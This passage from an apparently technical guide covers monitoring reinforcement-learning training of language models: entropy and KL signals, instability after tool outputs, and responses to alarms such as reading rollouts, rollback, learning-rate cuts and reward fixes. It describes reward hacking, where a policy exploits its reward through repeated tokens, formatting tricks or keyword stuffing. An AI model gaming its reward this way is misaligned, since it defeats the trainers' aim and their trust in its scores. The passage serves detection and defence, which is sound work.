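*Predictable GRPO* (2026) argues that a drop in entropy is fairly harmless once the reward has leveled off but dangerous while the reward is still changing, because the policy has then narrowed its options too soon. A sharp rise can also be a bad sign. In the unstable runs that *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* examined, entropy shot up as the reward began to collapse.

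All these signals can look normal when averaged over every kind of text. Microsoft (2026) observed long runs of tool-using agents that became unstable late in training while loss, reward, entropy and overall KL stayed steady. The instability was concentrated in text that followed a tool's output. Logging each signal separately for that text would make the problem easier to see.

### What to do when an alarm goes off

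Reading rollouts takes the fewest resources of any response and is the only one that does not alter the run. rlwatch's *Playbook* puts it first for reward alarms and suggests looking for repeated tokens, formatting tricks, unusual length and keyword stuffing. It helps to read a random sample as well as the rollouts with the highest surprisal or reward, since the extremes of a healthy run can look strange too. Reading takes a person's time, and hardware sits idle if the run has to wait.

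Rolling back to a checkpoint discards everything learned since. If the program saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and the alarm comes 40 steps after the trouble began, returning to the last checkpoint before the trouble loses about 90 steps on average. Repeating those steps with the same reward and settings may well lead to the same failure, so a rollback usually needs to be combined with another change.

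Lowering the learning rate slows both harmful and useful changes. For an entropy collapse, the rlwatch guide recommends cutting the rate by a factor of 5 to 10, but gives no data for its claim that this works 90 percent of the time. After a fivefold cut, the policy needs roughly five times as many steps to move as far. The guide advises against lowering the rate for reward hacking, because this would only delay the policy in finding the exploit.

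Raising the KL penalty limits drift directly but can also slow useful learning, since doubling the coefficient halves the divergence that the reward for a correct answer can offset. It also may not stop over-optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that over-optimization routinely occurs even under strict KL limits. If the rollouts show an exploit, correcting the reward works better, although it requires new labels or a new checker. Changing the reward, the penalty or the learning rate also changes what a healthy curve looks like, so the old thresholds may no longer apply.
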